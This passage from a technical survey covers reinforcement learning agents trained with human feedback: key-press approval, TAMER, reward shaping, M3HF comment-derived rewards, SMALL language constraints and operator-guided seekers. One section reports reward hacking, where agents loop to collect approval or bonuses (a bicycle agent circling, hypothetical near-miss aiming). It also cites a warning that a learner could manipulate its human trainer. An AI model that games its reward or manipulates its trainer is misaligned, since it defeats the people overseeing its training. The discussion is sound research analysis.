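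The design saved the observer a lot of work, but it makes the trend look better supported than it is. The agents with 60 games of feedback are the 50-game agents after more training, so early luck would benefit all the later copies. Only one observer gave feedback, and the researchers mention repeating a run with new random starting values only for their other experiment, on demonstrations. The game also already rewarded cooperation, so at most the feedback helped the agents learn to cooperate sooner.

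The observer's feedback could have helped by arriving earlier than the game's reward, which comes only after 160 hits. The observer could press the key as soon as both cannons pointed at the same ship. But each press rewarded the pair, so each agent still had to work out how its own action had contributed, which is the credit assignment problem. Suppose there are two ships, L and R, and agent 2 aims at L with probability q and at R otherwise. Agent 1's expected bonus is then q for aiming at L and 1 − q for aiming at R. If agent 2 moves at random, q is 0.5 and the feedback gives agent 1 no reason to prefer either ship.

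The screen shows where the other cannon is pointing, so an agent can learn to follow its partner, but only once the partner moves predictably. Both agents began by choosing 99% of their actions at random, a share that fell gradually to 10%. The early randomness may be why the first 20 games of feedback had so little effect.

### TAMER and the timing of feedback

Verma and Acar built on methods for training a single agent. The best known is TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), described in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009). Knox and Stone designed it for people with no knowledge of programming. The trainer presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. The agent ignores any reward from the environment and learns a function Ĥ(s, a) that predicts the trainer's feedback for taking action a in state s. It always takes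 the action with the highest prediction.

Unlike a Q-learner, a TAMER agent does not add up future rewards, which is equivalent to setting the discount factor γ to zero. Knox and Stone reasoned that an attentive trainer already considers the later effects of an action when judging it. The agent also learns nothing from silence, because the trainer may have looked away or may be satisfied. In Space Cannons, by contrast, a step without a key press entered the agents' memory without the bonus, so cooperation the observer missed looked less valuable than cooperation the observer noticed.

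Feedback also arrives late, since people need time to react. If actions follow one another quickly, TAMER divides the credit for each key press among several recent actions. Let f(x) be the probability density of a reaction delay of x seconds. An action that was on the screen from u to v seconds before the key press receives the credit

c = ∫ f(x) dx, taken from x = v to x = u

In Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, the agent acted about every 0.15 seconds. Knox and Stone assumed that the trainer's reaction delays were spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds. If the trainer presses the key just as an action ends, that action gets no credit, because it is too recent for the trainer to have reacted to it. The action before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

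Nineteen people trained agents in Mountain Car and nine in the puzzle game Tetris. By their third game, the Tetris agents cleared about 66 lines per game on average, by which point the other methods in the comparison had learned little or nothing. The best of those methods cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games. *Deep TAMER* (2017) extended the approach to agents with neural networks. Nine people each trained an agent to play a bowling video game for 15 minutes, and every agent matched or beat its trainer's average score.

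Verma and Acar's method is closer to the one in Knox and Stone's *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (2010), because it uses the environment's reward as well as the person's. Verma and Acar changed the game rather than modeling the observer or spreading credit over past actions. They lowered the frame rate, and lowered it further after the first key press so that the observer could reconsider whether the agents were still cooperating. A reaction time of 0.4 seconds, for example, delays the reward by 8 frames at 20 frames per second, but by only 2 frames at 5 frames per second. The observer also tended to hold the key too long after a ship had gone, so the researchers added a 1.5-second pause after each kill.

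Slowing the game down cannot correct feedback that comes too early. Thomaz (2006) found that people training a robot also gave rewards to encourage actions it had not yet taken. A rule that assigns credit only to past actions would then credit the wrong ones.

Verma and Acar let the observer pause the game and take a break to reduce fatigue. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a more questionable remedy that Knox and colleagues tried with TAMER. They made the agent behave worse whenever its trainer gave feedback less often. The trainers then gave more feedback, but the agent's performance suffered.

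### Learning from demonstrations

In a second experiment, two volunteers played Space Cannons themselves, without speaking to each other. The researchers recorded the screen, each player's actions and the resulting rewards for up to 200,000 steps. A deep Q-network normally learns from steps drawn at random from a memory of its own play. Here the agents also drew from the human recordings.

Agents that took half of their steps from the recordings and half from their own play did better than the baseline, but improved less than agents that learned from the observer's feedback. Agents that learned from the recordings alone did not learn to cooperate. Verma and Acar got similar results when they repeated the experiment with different starting values, so this finding is based on more runs than the one about key presses, but on the play of only two people.

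Verma and Acar suggest that the recordings contained too few of the situations that poor play leads to. The maximum in the Q-learning rule adds to this problem because it covers every available action, including those the volunteers never took. If the network overestimates the value of one of these actions, the recordings will not correct the error. An agent that also plays for itself can try the action and use the result to correct its estimate.

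The agents applied ordinary Q-learning to recordings that already included the game's rewards. Verma and Acar call this inverse reinforcement learning, though that term usually means inferring the reward a person is pursuing from their behavior. An earlier method, Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations, added a training term that makes the agent imitate the demonstrator's choices. Verma and Acar left out this term and think that may have limited the benefit.

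### Collecting approval instead of doing the task

Thomaz found that people who train agents tend to approve more often than they disapprove. This habit can backfire with a Q-learner. Suppose a trainer wants a robot to walk to a door 10 steps away and gives +1 for each step toward it and −0.5 for each step back. With γ = 0.99, a robot that walks straight to the door, ending the episode, collects a discounted total of about 9.6, while one that steps forward and back forever collects about 25.4. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, call such loops "positive circuits".

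An agent with γ = 0 avoids this trap, because it compares only +1 with −0.5 and steps forward. Knox and Stone noticed that earlier researchers had all discounted future human reward unusually heavily, and gave this as a justification for doing so. However, the trainer then has to judge every step, since the agent cannot work out how to reach a distant goal by itself. For simple tasks, Knox and Stone found another remedy. They let the task continue after the agent reached the goal, so that later approval no longer depended on staying away from it.

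In Space Cannons, the observer could only approve, and could hold down the key to keep approving. An even kill gave each agent 10, so a long enough stretch of joint aiming might have earned more than destroying the ship. Two agents could then have gained by continuing to aim at a ship together and narrowly missing it, unless the penalty for letting it through was large enough. Verma and Acar report no such behaviour. Agents that had learned it would have had only the game's own reward to learn from once feedback stopped, after 60 games at most.

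An agent might also influence the person giving approval. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* warns that an agent which learns its reward from a person during training could manipulate that person, and so the learning process. An agent that only reacts to key presses in a shooting game has few ways to do this, but an agent's behaviour can affect how people teach, as when trainers gave more feedback to a deliberately worse agent.

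### Potential-based shaping

Hand-written bonuses can create similar loops. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes an experiment in which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding toward the goal but did not punish it for riding away, so it circled the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres and collected the bonus on part of each lap.

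Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of bonus that avoids the problem. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and pays the agent for moving from s to s′

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Moving to a state with a higher potential generally earns a bonus, and moving back costs the agent what it gained. Over a whole sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted bonuses add up to

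[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Everything cancels except the potential of the starting state, which the agent cannot influence. If an episode ends, its final state must have potential zero. The bonus therefore changes every policy's return by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further knowledge of the environment, any other form of bonus may make a worse policy look best, unless it simply rescales the reward.

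The reward from the observer's key press does not have this form. Suppose that Φ is 1 while both cannons aim at the same ship and 0 otherwise, and that γ = 0.99. The agents would gain 0.99 for coming together, lose 0.01 for each further step together and lose 1 on separating. If they separated after 20 steps together, the discounted total would be exactly zero. An observer who held the key throughout could have given them 20 points, and nothing would be deducted when they separated. A designer could instead fit a function to the observer's key presses and use it as Φ, which would restore the guarantee even if the observer's judgment were poor.

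The guarantee is weaker with several agents. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, proved that potential-based bonuses leave a game's Nash equilibria unchanged, but the bonuses can still affect which equilibrium the agents reach. In their test game, agent 1 chooses between a safe route with a reward of 9 and a risky one with a reward of 10 if both agents then pick the same action and −10 if they don't. No people took part. The researchers wrote the bonuses beforehand and ran each version 100 times.

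Without bonuses, the agents learned to take the risky route and match in 72% of cases. With a potential that favoured matching, they did so in 100%. With a potential that favoured mismatching, they never matched, but settled on the safe route, which is also an equilibrium, instead of learning to mismatch. Only a bonus without the potential-based form made them mismatch consistently. It gave a reward of 10 for entering the risky route and 30 for reaching the mismatch, which brought the total reward to 30 for mismatching, compared with 20 for matching and 9 for the safe route.

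A teacher may want to change a game's equilibria, which potential-based bonuses cannot do. For example, no such bonus can make cooperation stable in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, but payments from Baumann and colleagues' planner could. In the repeated game, where the threat of retaliation can support cooperation, Devlin and Kudenko cite work in which a shaped agent led an unshaped one to a higher average reward.

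### Approving the attempt or the result

Researchers have continued to study human advice in other forms, including natural-language comments and human control of an agent during training. *Teaching Social Behavior through Human Reinforcement for Ad hoc Teamwork* (2018) had already proposed TAMER for agents that must work with unfamiliar partners. Islam (2023) observed that most research on advising reinforcement learners had used games and advice from trained agents, and that few researchers had examined how human demonstrations could improve human-agent collaboration in complex, realistic settings.

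Verma and Acar proposed a harder version of Space Cannons, with some weak ships that one cannon can destroy alone. This would turn the game into a Stag Hunt and make it matter exactly what the observer approves. Suppose a weak ship gives a lone agent a reward of 6, while a strong ship gives each agent 10 if both attack it and nothing otherwise. If the partner attacks the strong ship a quarter of the time, an agent that attacks it earns 2.5 on average.

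An observer who rewards every attack on the strong ship, whether or not the partner joins in, needs a bonus above 3.5 to make attacking the ship the better choice. An observer who rewards only joint attacks gives the bonus a quarter as often, so it must be above 14. The volunteer in the original experiment gave 1 point per press, and only for cooperation that was already under way.

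## Human comments on the recorded play of a cooking team

A comment in words can identify the agent, the object and the mistake, which a key press in Space Cannons could not. To use comments in training, a designer has to decide how to turn them into numbers and how much to weight those numbers relative to the reward the agents already receive.

In an early attempt using simulated soccer, Kuhlmann, Stone and colleagues (2004) trained three "keepers" to keep the ball away from two opponents in a 20-metre square (*Guiding a Reinforcement Learner with Natural Language Advice*). The keepers received a constant reward for each time step they kept possession. A keeper with the ball could hold it or pass to either teammate, and estimated how long the episode would last under each option. The advice consisted of rules such as "hold the ball if no opponent is within 8 metres". Whenever a rule applied,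 a separate component added 2.0 to the estimated value of a recommended action or subtracted 2.0 from that of a discouraged one.

The advice changed the keepers' estimates but not their reward, so they could unlearn it. If the correct value of holding was 9 and the advice added 2, a keeper could lower its own estimate to 7 to bring the total back to 9.

Kuhlmann and colleagues tested four rules in five training runs each, giving every rule to all three keepers. Keepers advised to hold the ball when no opponent was near, or to pass to a teammate in an empty quarter of the field, ended up keeping possession longer but learned no faster. Advice to pass along open lanes helped less, and a warning against passing along the edges made no consistent difference. Combined rules usually did worse than single ones, though still better than no advice. Kuhlmann and colleagues suspect that conflicting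 rules cancelled each other out. For example, when no opponent is within 8 metres and the lane to a teammate is clear, holding and passing both gain 2.0, so the keeper's preference between them doesn't change.

The researchers wrote these rules in a formal language for soccer coaches. They separately tested a translator from English into this language, which got about a third of new sentences completely right and most of the rest mostly right.

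### Inferring what a teacher values

In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) let teachers write whatever they liked. In their game, a learner had 8 seconds to steer a robot to collect coloured shapes, each worth between −10 and 10 points. Only the teacher could see the values. When 104 pairs of people played ten rounds each, teachers praised or criticised what the learner had done ("Good job") in 63% of rounds. They described the shapes ("I think Yellow is bad") in 34%, and pointed out what the learner should have done ("Top left would have been better") in 6%.

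The researchers then replaced the human learner with a program. It gives each message a score ζ for how positive it sounds, such as +17 for "Keep it up excellent" and −16 for the remark about yellow. It also works out which features of the game the message refers to, and assumes that

ζ = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + noise

where fₖ measures how far the message concerns feature k and wₖ is the value the teacher places on that feature. The program estimates the values w from the messages. The remark about yellow concerns one feature, so it directly lowers the estimate for yellow. "Good job" covers everything the learner has just collected, and the program has to spread the credit over all of it.

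In live games with 148 new participants, the program's best version averaged 42.8% of the highest possible score. Human learners, who had the advantage of seeing their own scores, averaged 44.3%. The program's best version assumed that when a teacher names something without comment ("pink circles"), it is a recommendation, and that whatever the teacher leaves out is unimportant. A version without these assumptions reached 34.7%.

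Every game had a single learner. In a team, "Good job" might refer to one agent or to all of them, and "Top left would have been better" might be good advice for one agent and bad advice for its neighbour.

### From a comment to a reward

*M3HF* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), short for multi-agent reinforcement learning from multi-phase human feedback of mixed quality, presents a method for training a team with such comments. The agents first train on the environment's reward with independent PPO (IPPO), in which each agent runs its own copy of the PPO algorithm. Training pauses after a set number of episodes, or when the agents stop improving, which the program detects by comparing their average return over the latest K episodes with the average over the K episodes before. The program then records the agents playing with their current policies. A person watches the video and writes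 a comment, at most five times in a training run.

A large language model first divides the comment into instructions for particular agents and instructions for everyone. For each agent, it then chooses a reward template and fills in the details, which produces a one-line function that calculates a reward from what the agent observes and does. The main templates are listed below. The first comment comes from Wang and colleagues, and the others are invented.

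| Template | Reward | Comment it might suit |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | minus the distance between two things | "The red chef should get the onion" |
| Action | 1 when the agent takes a given action | "Blue should do more chopping" |
| Status | 1 while an object is in a given state | "Get the lettuce chopped" |
| Proximity | a fixed amount within a given distance | "Green should stay near the plates" |
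| Time | a penalty that grows with each step | "Hurry up" |
| Success | a fixed amount when a condition is met | "Serve a salad with all three vegetables" |

Another template adds several of these together, which can reward the wrong behaviour when the parts of an instruction depend on one another. Suppose a commentator writes that blue should fetch the plate once the onion is chopped. If the language model adds a distance reward for the plate to a status reward for the onion, blue gets more reward for standing beside the plate from the start, even if nobody has chopped the onion. The success template could express the condition correctly, but the language model has to select it.

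The first step, dividing the comment among the agents, can also go wrong. In the example of the red chef and the onion, Wang and colleagues treat the red chef as agent 1. But they told the language model that agents 1, 2 and 3 are a green, a rose and a blue chef, and asked it to number the agents from 0 in its reply. The model could easily assign a comment about the red chef to the wrong agent.

### The onion comment in numbers

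Suppose that the comment reaches the right chef. Its new reward is

R = −√[ (x_chef − x_onion)² + (y_chef − y_onion)² ]

where x and y are positions on the grid. The chef receives −4 per step when it is four cells from the onion and −1 when it is next to it.

The new reward joins a pool that already contains the original one. Number the rewards in the pool from the oldest, 1, to the newest, M. The newest starts with a weight of 1/(M + 1), and the weight of every older reward m changes to

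wₘ ← wₘ · α^(M−m)

where α is a constant between 0 and 1. Older rewards therefore fade faster. The program divides all the weights by their sum so that they add up to 1, and the chef trains on the weighted total.

Wang and colleagues do not give a value for α, so take 0.9. The original reward's weight drops from 1 to 0.9 and the onion reward starts at 1/3. Dividing both by their sum gives 0.73 and 0.27, so in the next round the red chef learns from

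0.73 × (original reward) − 0.27 × (distance to the onion)

Moving from four cells away to one cell away is worth 0.81 per step. The chef can learn from that difference long before the team delivers its first salad.

After this round of training, the program checks whether the new policy earns more of the original reward than the previous one did. If so, the program adds a constant β to the weight of the newest comment. Otherwise, it subtracts β, but never lets the weight fall below zero. The table assumes that β is 0.1, that the team improved after the onion comment, and that the weights are again scaled to add up to 1.

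| Stage | Original reward | Onion comment | Second comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any comment | 1 | – | – |
| After the onion comment | 0.73 | 0.27 | – |
| After the team improves | 0.66 | 0.34 | – |
| After a second comment | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.23 |

The original reward is the oldest in the pool, so its weight falls fastest. With α = 0.9 and no adjustments by β, that weight would be about 0.20 after five comments.

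The onion reward also penalizes the red chef for being away from the onion after it has fetched and chopped it, which the commentator did not ask for. Suppose that chopping a vegetable earns 10 points of the original reward, as it does in Wang and colleagues' game, and the next job is to chop a tomato four cells from the onion. With the weights 0.73 and 0.27, chopping the tomato is worth 7.3. If the job takes ten steps, the red chef loses 8.1 compared with waiting next to the onion. It also receives the 7.3 if another chef chops the tomato, because the original reward goes to the whole team. A finished salad would be worth far more than either amount, but the chefs have to learn to make one first.

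Before the comment, all three chefs shared the same reward. Now the red chef's reward differs from the other two chefs' reward, like that of the footballer who gets a bonus for the goals he scores himself. A comment that helps one chef learn its part can also lead it to neglect the rest of the work, until the commentator notices and writes another comment.

### Three chefs and a salad

Wang and colleagues tested M3HF on a version of the cooking game Overcooked. Three chefs on a 7 × 7 grid must chop a lettuce and a tomato, put them on one plate and deliver it. A harder recipe also includes an onion. The chefs choose actions such as "get onion" or "go to cutting board 1", and each sees only the 5 × 5 square around it. They gain 200 points for a correct salad and 10 for each chop, and lose 0.1 at every time step. The penalty for delivering the wrong food is 50 points in the paper's main text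 but 5 in its appendix. An episode ends when the chefs deliver the right salad or after 200 steps.

In one of the three kitchens, a counter separates the chefs so that none of them can do the whole job alone. Wang and colleagues compared M3HF with IPPO, a version of PPO that evaluates the agents centrally during training, and an earlier method designed for these higher-level actions. Each method trained for about 25,000 episodes, with three random starting points. M3HF did best with both recipes in all three kitchens.

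It is hard to tell how much of M3HF's gain came from the comments, because M3HF also gave the agents much more frequent rewards, while the other methods learned from the original reward alone. A programmer who had never watched the chefs could have written a bonus for approaching vegetables, which might have produced some of the improvement.

The tests in which Wang and colleagues removed parts of the method are more informative. They ran these tests in the second kitchen with the three-vegetable salad, where a perfect episode earns a little under 230.

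| Version | Average return |
|---|---|
| Comments converted directly into rewards | 45.3 ± 5.2 |
| Language model assigns comments and fills templates, weights not adjusted | 68.7 ± 4.1 |
| Full M3HF | 102.7 ± 10.8 |
| One round of comments at the start | 43.1 ± 10.3 |

Both the templates and the adjustment of weights thus appear to help, although each version was run only three times. The last row is harder to interpret because the team received less feedback and also received it earlier, before the chefs had done much worth commenting on. Testing five comments at the start, or a single comment halfway through, would have shown whether the number or the timing mattered more.

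Another table in the paper gives M3HF a score of 164.8, measured at iteration 400 of 1,000. The 102.7 might be so much lower because it is an average over the whole run, including the early period when the chefs rarely finished a salad. But Wang and colleagues do not explain the difference, so the two numbers can't be assumed to measure the same thing.

They also do not state who wrote the comments, how many people took part or how much those people knew about the game. This omission is important because the method is meant for commentators of varying skill. Without these details, the published results cannot show whether an ordinary viewer would write comments as useful as those of a researcher who knows which templates are available.

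Wang and colleagues also tried M3HF in a simulated five-a-side football match. The commentator typically watched a 60-second video covering the first attack and gave advice such as "agents should run into space". The team trained with M3HF won more often than teams trained with the other methods and did better on most other measures, including good shots.

### False praise and a machine commentator

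To test the effect of bad feedback, Wang and colleagues replaced the useful comments with simulated poor ones in every round. For example, a video of the chefs coordinating badly received the comment that they had made two salads and that there was "Nothing to improve". The team ended up performing only slightly worse than one trained with ordinary IPPO.

However, false praise of this kind is a mild test. It contains no instruction, so a template has little to turn into a harmful reward. A viewer who misunderstood the recipe might instead urge the chefs to serve the lettuce whole, and the language model could easily convert that into a reward for delivering the wrong food. The experiment also did not mix good and bad comments, although a team with several commentators would probably receive both.

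In another test, Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model that can process video as well as text, replaced the human commentator. It received the recordings at one frame per second, and its comments produced little benefit. In one example, the human noted that the chefs had used the wrong vegetable and had to cut and mix the food before serving it, while the model recommended that they "improve coordination", which is difficult to express as a reward. The model's instructions may have contributed to the poor result, because they described single moves and a general "interact" action but not the higher-level actions that the chefs chose from.

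Later video models may well spot such mistakes, but the 2024 result is not evidence either way. *MisoDICE* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2025) uses a language model to help separate expert recordings of team play from poorer ones, so that other agents can imitate the expert play. This is easier than diagnosing errors because it requires judging the team as a whole, while a useful comment in the kitchen has to identify what a particular chef did wrong.

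### When the filter misjudges a comment

M3HF raises a comment's weight if the agents earn more of the original reward after the next round of training than before it. But agents usually improve with training anyway. If the team's return rises from 60 to 80 in a round in which it would have reached 90 without the comment, M3HF raises the comment's weight even though the comment did harm. It also lowers the weight of good advice that takes more than one round to help.

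A more reliable test would train a second copy of the team without the comment and compare the two. This applies the idea of the difference reward to a comment instead of an agent. It would require much more training here. With five rounds in 25,000 episodes, each comparison would take about 5,000 extra episodes, and testing the instructions to each chef separately would take several times as many.

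Testing each chef's instructions separately would be useful because all three chefs share the original reward. If good advice to the red chef adds 30 points and bad advice to the blue chef loses 10, the team gains 20 and both instructions gain weight. Even if the language model assigns each part of the comment to the right chef, the filter scores all the parts by the same result.

The filter also causes problems when the original reward leaves out something people care about. Suppose the kitchen's managers want the chefs to wash their hands, which takes ten steps and earns no reward. Washing delays the salad, so the team loses 1 point. A commentator who asks for handwashing is right about the system-wide goal, but the filter gives the comment less weight, as if it were a mistake. It does the same to any advice that gives up some measured reward for an unmeasured benefit, even though correcting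 an incomplete reward is one of the main reasons to ask people for feedback.

M3HF assumes that all agents share the same original reward, so Wang and colleagues did not test it in a social dilemma. Applying its rule to the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma shows what could happen if each agent had its own reward. Suppose two agents are defecting and earning 1 each, and a commentator tells them both to cooperate. If both do, each earns 3 and the comment gains weight. If only the first agent cooperates, its reward falls to 0 and the second agent's rises to 4, so the filter weakens the comment for the agent that followed it and strengthens it for the one that didn't. The filter can therefore weaken good advice when the agents don't change together.

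Kuhlmann and colleagues' keepers faced a simpler version of this problem. Their reward was time in possession, which was exactly what the researchers wanted, so the keepers could safely overrule advice that reduced it.

### The robustness proof

Wang and colleagues support the filter with a mathematical result. Let J(π) be the expected return of a policy π under the original reward, π₀ the policy at the beginning and πₖ the policy after k rounds. The result is that

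E[J(πₖ)] ≥ E[J(π₀)] − ε

where ε is small. In other words, noisy feedback should not make an agent much worse on average than it was at the start. But the agents start untrained, so the inequality could hold even if comments cancelled nearly everything they would otherwise have learned. A stronger guarantee would compare πₖ with a policy trained for the same time without comments.

The proof also assumes that errors in the feedback average to zero for every state and action. A person who has misunderstood the recipe will make the same mistake every time, so their errors will not average to zero.

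Even errors that average out can cause harm, because agents choose whatever looks best. Suppose method A is worth 5 and method B is worth 4, and a comment raises or lowers B's apparent value by 3 with equal probability. Half the time B appears to be worth 7, so the agent picks it and gets 4. The rest of the time it picks A and gets 5. It averages 4.5, but it would have gotten 5 without the comment.

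The proof does not account for this effect when it sets the average error to zero for the agent's learned policy. In the example, the error is +3 when the agent picks B and zero when it picks A. The average error is therefore +1.5, even though the comment is as likely to understate B's value as to overstate it.

Two further steps in the proof are doubtful. First, it relies on the original reward keeping a significant weight, but does not derive this from the rules. If the original reward is the first in the pool, the decay rule in the main text reduces its weight the most. The appendix gives a different rule, which decays only the newest reward. Second, the proof assumes that the learning algorithm comes close to the best policy for a fixed reward, but does not account for the other chefs changing their policies too.

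The proof gives little reason to expect M3HF to cope well with poor comments, though it may still do so in practice. In *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026) study agents that learn from a fixed collection of human preferences. They make the harsher assumption that some fraction of these preferences may be wrong in any way, including deliberately. That assumption covers a commentator who is consistently mistaken, although the feedback consists of comparisons rather than comments.

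### Rules that can cost reward

A plain-language rule can also serve as a constraint, which, unlike advice, does not have to raise the original reward. Wang, Fang and colleagues took this approach in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints* (2026), with a method called SMALL. Ziyan Wang led both this project and M3HF. In SMALL, a person writes a rule in advance, such as to reach a target without colliding or entering the blue circles, and does not watch the agents learn.

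One language model shortens the rule to its essentials. A program describes in words what each agent currently sees, such as a hazard 3 metres to the north, and a text encoder measures how closely that description matches the rule. A second language model decides whether the agent is breaking the rule. The agent's cost at that moment is

c = v · max(0, s)

where v is 1 if the second model detects a violation and 0 otherwise, and s is the closeness of the match. A violation with a match of 0.6 therefore costs 0.6, and merely being near a hazard costs nothing.

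If J_r is the team's expected reward and J_c its expected total cost, the agents learn to maximise

J_r − λJ_c

The number λ determines how much reward the team should give up to avoid a violation. With λ = 2, for example, the team should give up as many as 2 points of reward to avoid one unit of cost. M3HF's filter would weaken any instruction that reduced the reward, even slightly.

Wang and colleagues tested SMALL on navigation in a grid, on simulated robots, and on a motorway where five learning cars drive among five others under rules from the UK Highway Code. The table gives averages over three runs for two four-legged robots in the easiest form of the robot task. HAPPO is a PPO-based method for teams. All versions received a numerical encoding of the rule. The researchers counted actual violations only to evaluate the agents, not to train them.

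| Version | Reward | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| HAPPO without costs | 12.5 | 22.4 |
| SMALL | 11.6 | 5.8 |
| SMALL with a random encoding of the rule | 13.9 | 34.5 |
| SMALL without the yes-or-no judgment | 5.1 | 4.8 |

SMALL reduced violations by about three quarters and reward by 7%. The drop in violations depended on the content of the rule, since a random encoding produced more violations than using no penalties. Without the second language model's judgment, the robots were penalized for any situation that resembled the rule and became too cautious to do much. The paper also lists a version without that model, which earned a reward of 12.5 with 10.8 violations, but does not make clear how it differs from the one in the last row.

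In some of the motorway tests, SMALL reduced violations but earned 10–15% less reward. Some violations remained in every setting, and Wang and colleagues offer no formal guarantee of safety. SMALL also has no equivalent of M3HF's filter, so a team would learn to follow a badly chosen rule as readily as a good one.

Most of the rules concerned one agent and a hazard, or two agents that might collide. An observer can tell whether an agent has broken such a rule by looking at what is near it. But a team can exceed a limit on how much it may take from a shared supply even when each agent takes a modest amount, and a program that checks each agent's surroundings separately would miss this. Wang and colleagues leave such group-level rules to later work.

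## Taking over agents' actions during training

An override changes an agent's behaviour at once because the teacher acts in the agent's place, whereas a comment has an effect only after a program has turned it into a reward and the agent has trained on that reward. The agent can learn from an override by copying the teacher's action, as seekers in a game of hide-and-seek did with a person in one experiment. It can also treat the action as its own and learn from the reward that follows. In another experiment, three firefighting aircraft learned this way while a language model steered them.

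### Guiding seekers one at a time

In *Enabling Multi-Robot Collaboration from Single-Human Guidance*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a version of hide-and-seek in which the seekers have to work together. In simulation, up to four seekers chase up to four hiders around a 50-metre square arena with five obstacles. The hiders move at 8 metres per second and the seekers at 5, so a seeker cannot catch a hider just by chasing it across open ground. The seekers succeed only if they catch every hider within two minutes. Each seeker observes its surroundings within 16 metres, the obstacles it has already passed and the positions of the other seekers. The hiders follow a fixed escape rule.

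The seekers also start with a fixed rule to chase the nearest hider in view. A human operator watches and steps in only when it seems worthwhile, by selecting a seeker and clicking where it should go next. The other seekers keep following their rule, and the operator can switch to another one at any time. By positioning seekers one at a time, one person can demonstrate an ambush that would normally take several people.

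The operator played ten episodes with each combination of seekers and hiders, which took 40 minutes in total. Ji and colleagues also recorded 800 episodes per combination in which every seeker followed the fixed rule. Each recorded step pairs what a seeker saw, s, with where it went next, a. The policy π learns to predict a by minimising the average of

‖π(s) − a‖²

over the recordings. This is imitation, and no reward enters into it. The network first trained on the recordings of the fixed rule. The researchers then froze the layers that interpret the image and adjusted only the final layers, using the episodes with the operator. Half of each training batch came from steps under human control and half from steps without it, so that the seekers would not forget their ordinary behaviour while learning the operator's moves.

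### Predicting what teammates will do

A click records where the operator sent a seeker but not why. The operator may have sent it behind a wall because a teammate was driving a hider that way, and a network that ignores the teammate could learn to go behind walls at the wrong time. Ji and colleagues tried three ways to account for teammates. In the simplest, one network predicted the teammates' moves and passed them to a second network, which chose the seeker's own move. Another combined the two networks' internal representations instead of using the finished predictions. The last trained a single network to predict the whole team's moves from one seeker's view, then reused its image layers to choose that seeker's moves. Because the seekers look alike, the network listed them by distance from the seeker whose view it was using.

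The table gives success rates for four seekers against four hiders, over 450 simulated episodes for each trained policy.

| Seekers' policy | Used human data | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule (chase the nearest hider) | No | 48.7% |
| Network copying the rule's next step | No | 19.1% |
| Network copying the rule five steps ahead | No | 81.3% |
| The same, with further training on the operator's episodes | Yes | 80.7% |
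| Predicted teammate moves as input | Yes | 73.6% |
| Combined representations | Yes | 81.6% |
| One network predicting the whole team | Yes | 94.2% |

Most of the improvement over the fixed rule came without human help. A seeker that heads for where the chase will be in five steps can take a shorter path, and this alone raised the success rate from 48.7% to 81.3%. Human data did not help a network that had not learned to predict its teammates. The table omits the whole-team network's results before training on the operator's episodes, so it does not show how much of the last 13 points came from the operator. With three seekers against three hiders, the best team succeeded in 84.2% of episodes, compared with 36.4% for the fixed rule.

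A separate test gives a better idea of what the operator's time was worth. Ji and colleagues paired one seeker that followed the fixed rule with one that had learned from 10, 20 or 40 minutes of guidance. They report the results as gains relative to the network that copied five steps ahead. Working back from the final success rates gives approximately these values:

| Human guidance | Two seekers, one hider | Two seekers, two hiders |
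|---|---|---|
| None (copying five steps ahead) | 55% | 35% |
| 10 minutes | 67% | 46% |
| 20 minutes | 71% | 52% |
| 40 minutes | 79% | 56% |

The first step in each column combines the change of network with the first 10 minutes of guidance. The later steps reflect the guidance alone, and the extra 30 minutes added about 11 points in both settings. When the researchers hid the teammate's position from the trained seeker, success fell from 79% to 66% with one hider and from 56% to 48% with two, so the seeker had learned to respond to its partner, at least to some extent. Hiding the position made no difference to the network that copied five steps ahead.

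Ji and colleagues also tested the method on small wheeled robots in a 5-metre arena, after another 45 minutes of human guidance. With three seekers and three hiders, teams that mixed the whole-team network with the five-steps-ahead network succeeded in 16 of 20 episodes, compared with 11 for the fixed rule and 9 for the five-steps-ahead network alone. With only 20 episodes, the lead of five over the fixed rule could be luck. With two seekers and either one or two hiders, the mixed team won only one more episode than the fixed rule. An expert gave all the guidance, so it is unclear how well an ordinary operator would do.

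### Three aircraft and a wildfire

In *LLM-Mediated Guidance of MARL Systems* (Siedler and Gemp, 2025), the agents learn from reward, and the teacher changes only their actions. Three aircraft fight a wildfire on a simulated island. Each aircraft flies at a constant speed, steers left or right and can drop water. It observes its own position and direction, whether it is carrying water, where the nearest tree is, whether that tree is burning, and a small camera image of the ground below. The aircraft receive rewards for putting out burning trees and smaller rewards for wetting healthy trees and collecting water. They are penalized for leaving the area.

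The teacher comes in two versions, which Siedler and Gemp call controllers. The rule-based controller fills in a template with the positions of the aircraft and the fires, and instructs each aircraft to go to its closest fire. The natural-language controller gives a language model similar information plus the location of a village, and prompts it for a strategy to put out all the fires. The mediator, also a language model, turns either controller's message into a list of tasks, each sending one aircraft to one of nine areas, such as the top right. While a task lasts, the mediator's actions replace those of the aircraft's own policy.

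A person could type instructions into the simulator, but in the experiments a language model took the person's place. Siedler and Gemp used two small models, Llama-3.1-8B Instruct from Meta and Pharia-1-LLM-7B-control-aligned from Aleph Alpha, Siedler's employer. The results therefore depend on how well models of that size can plan, and are weak evidence of how well a person would guide the aircraft.

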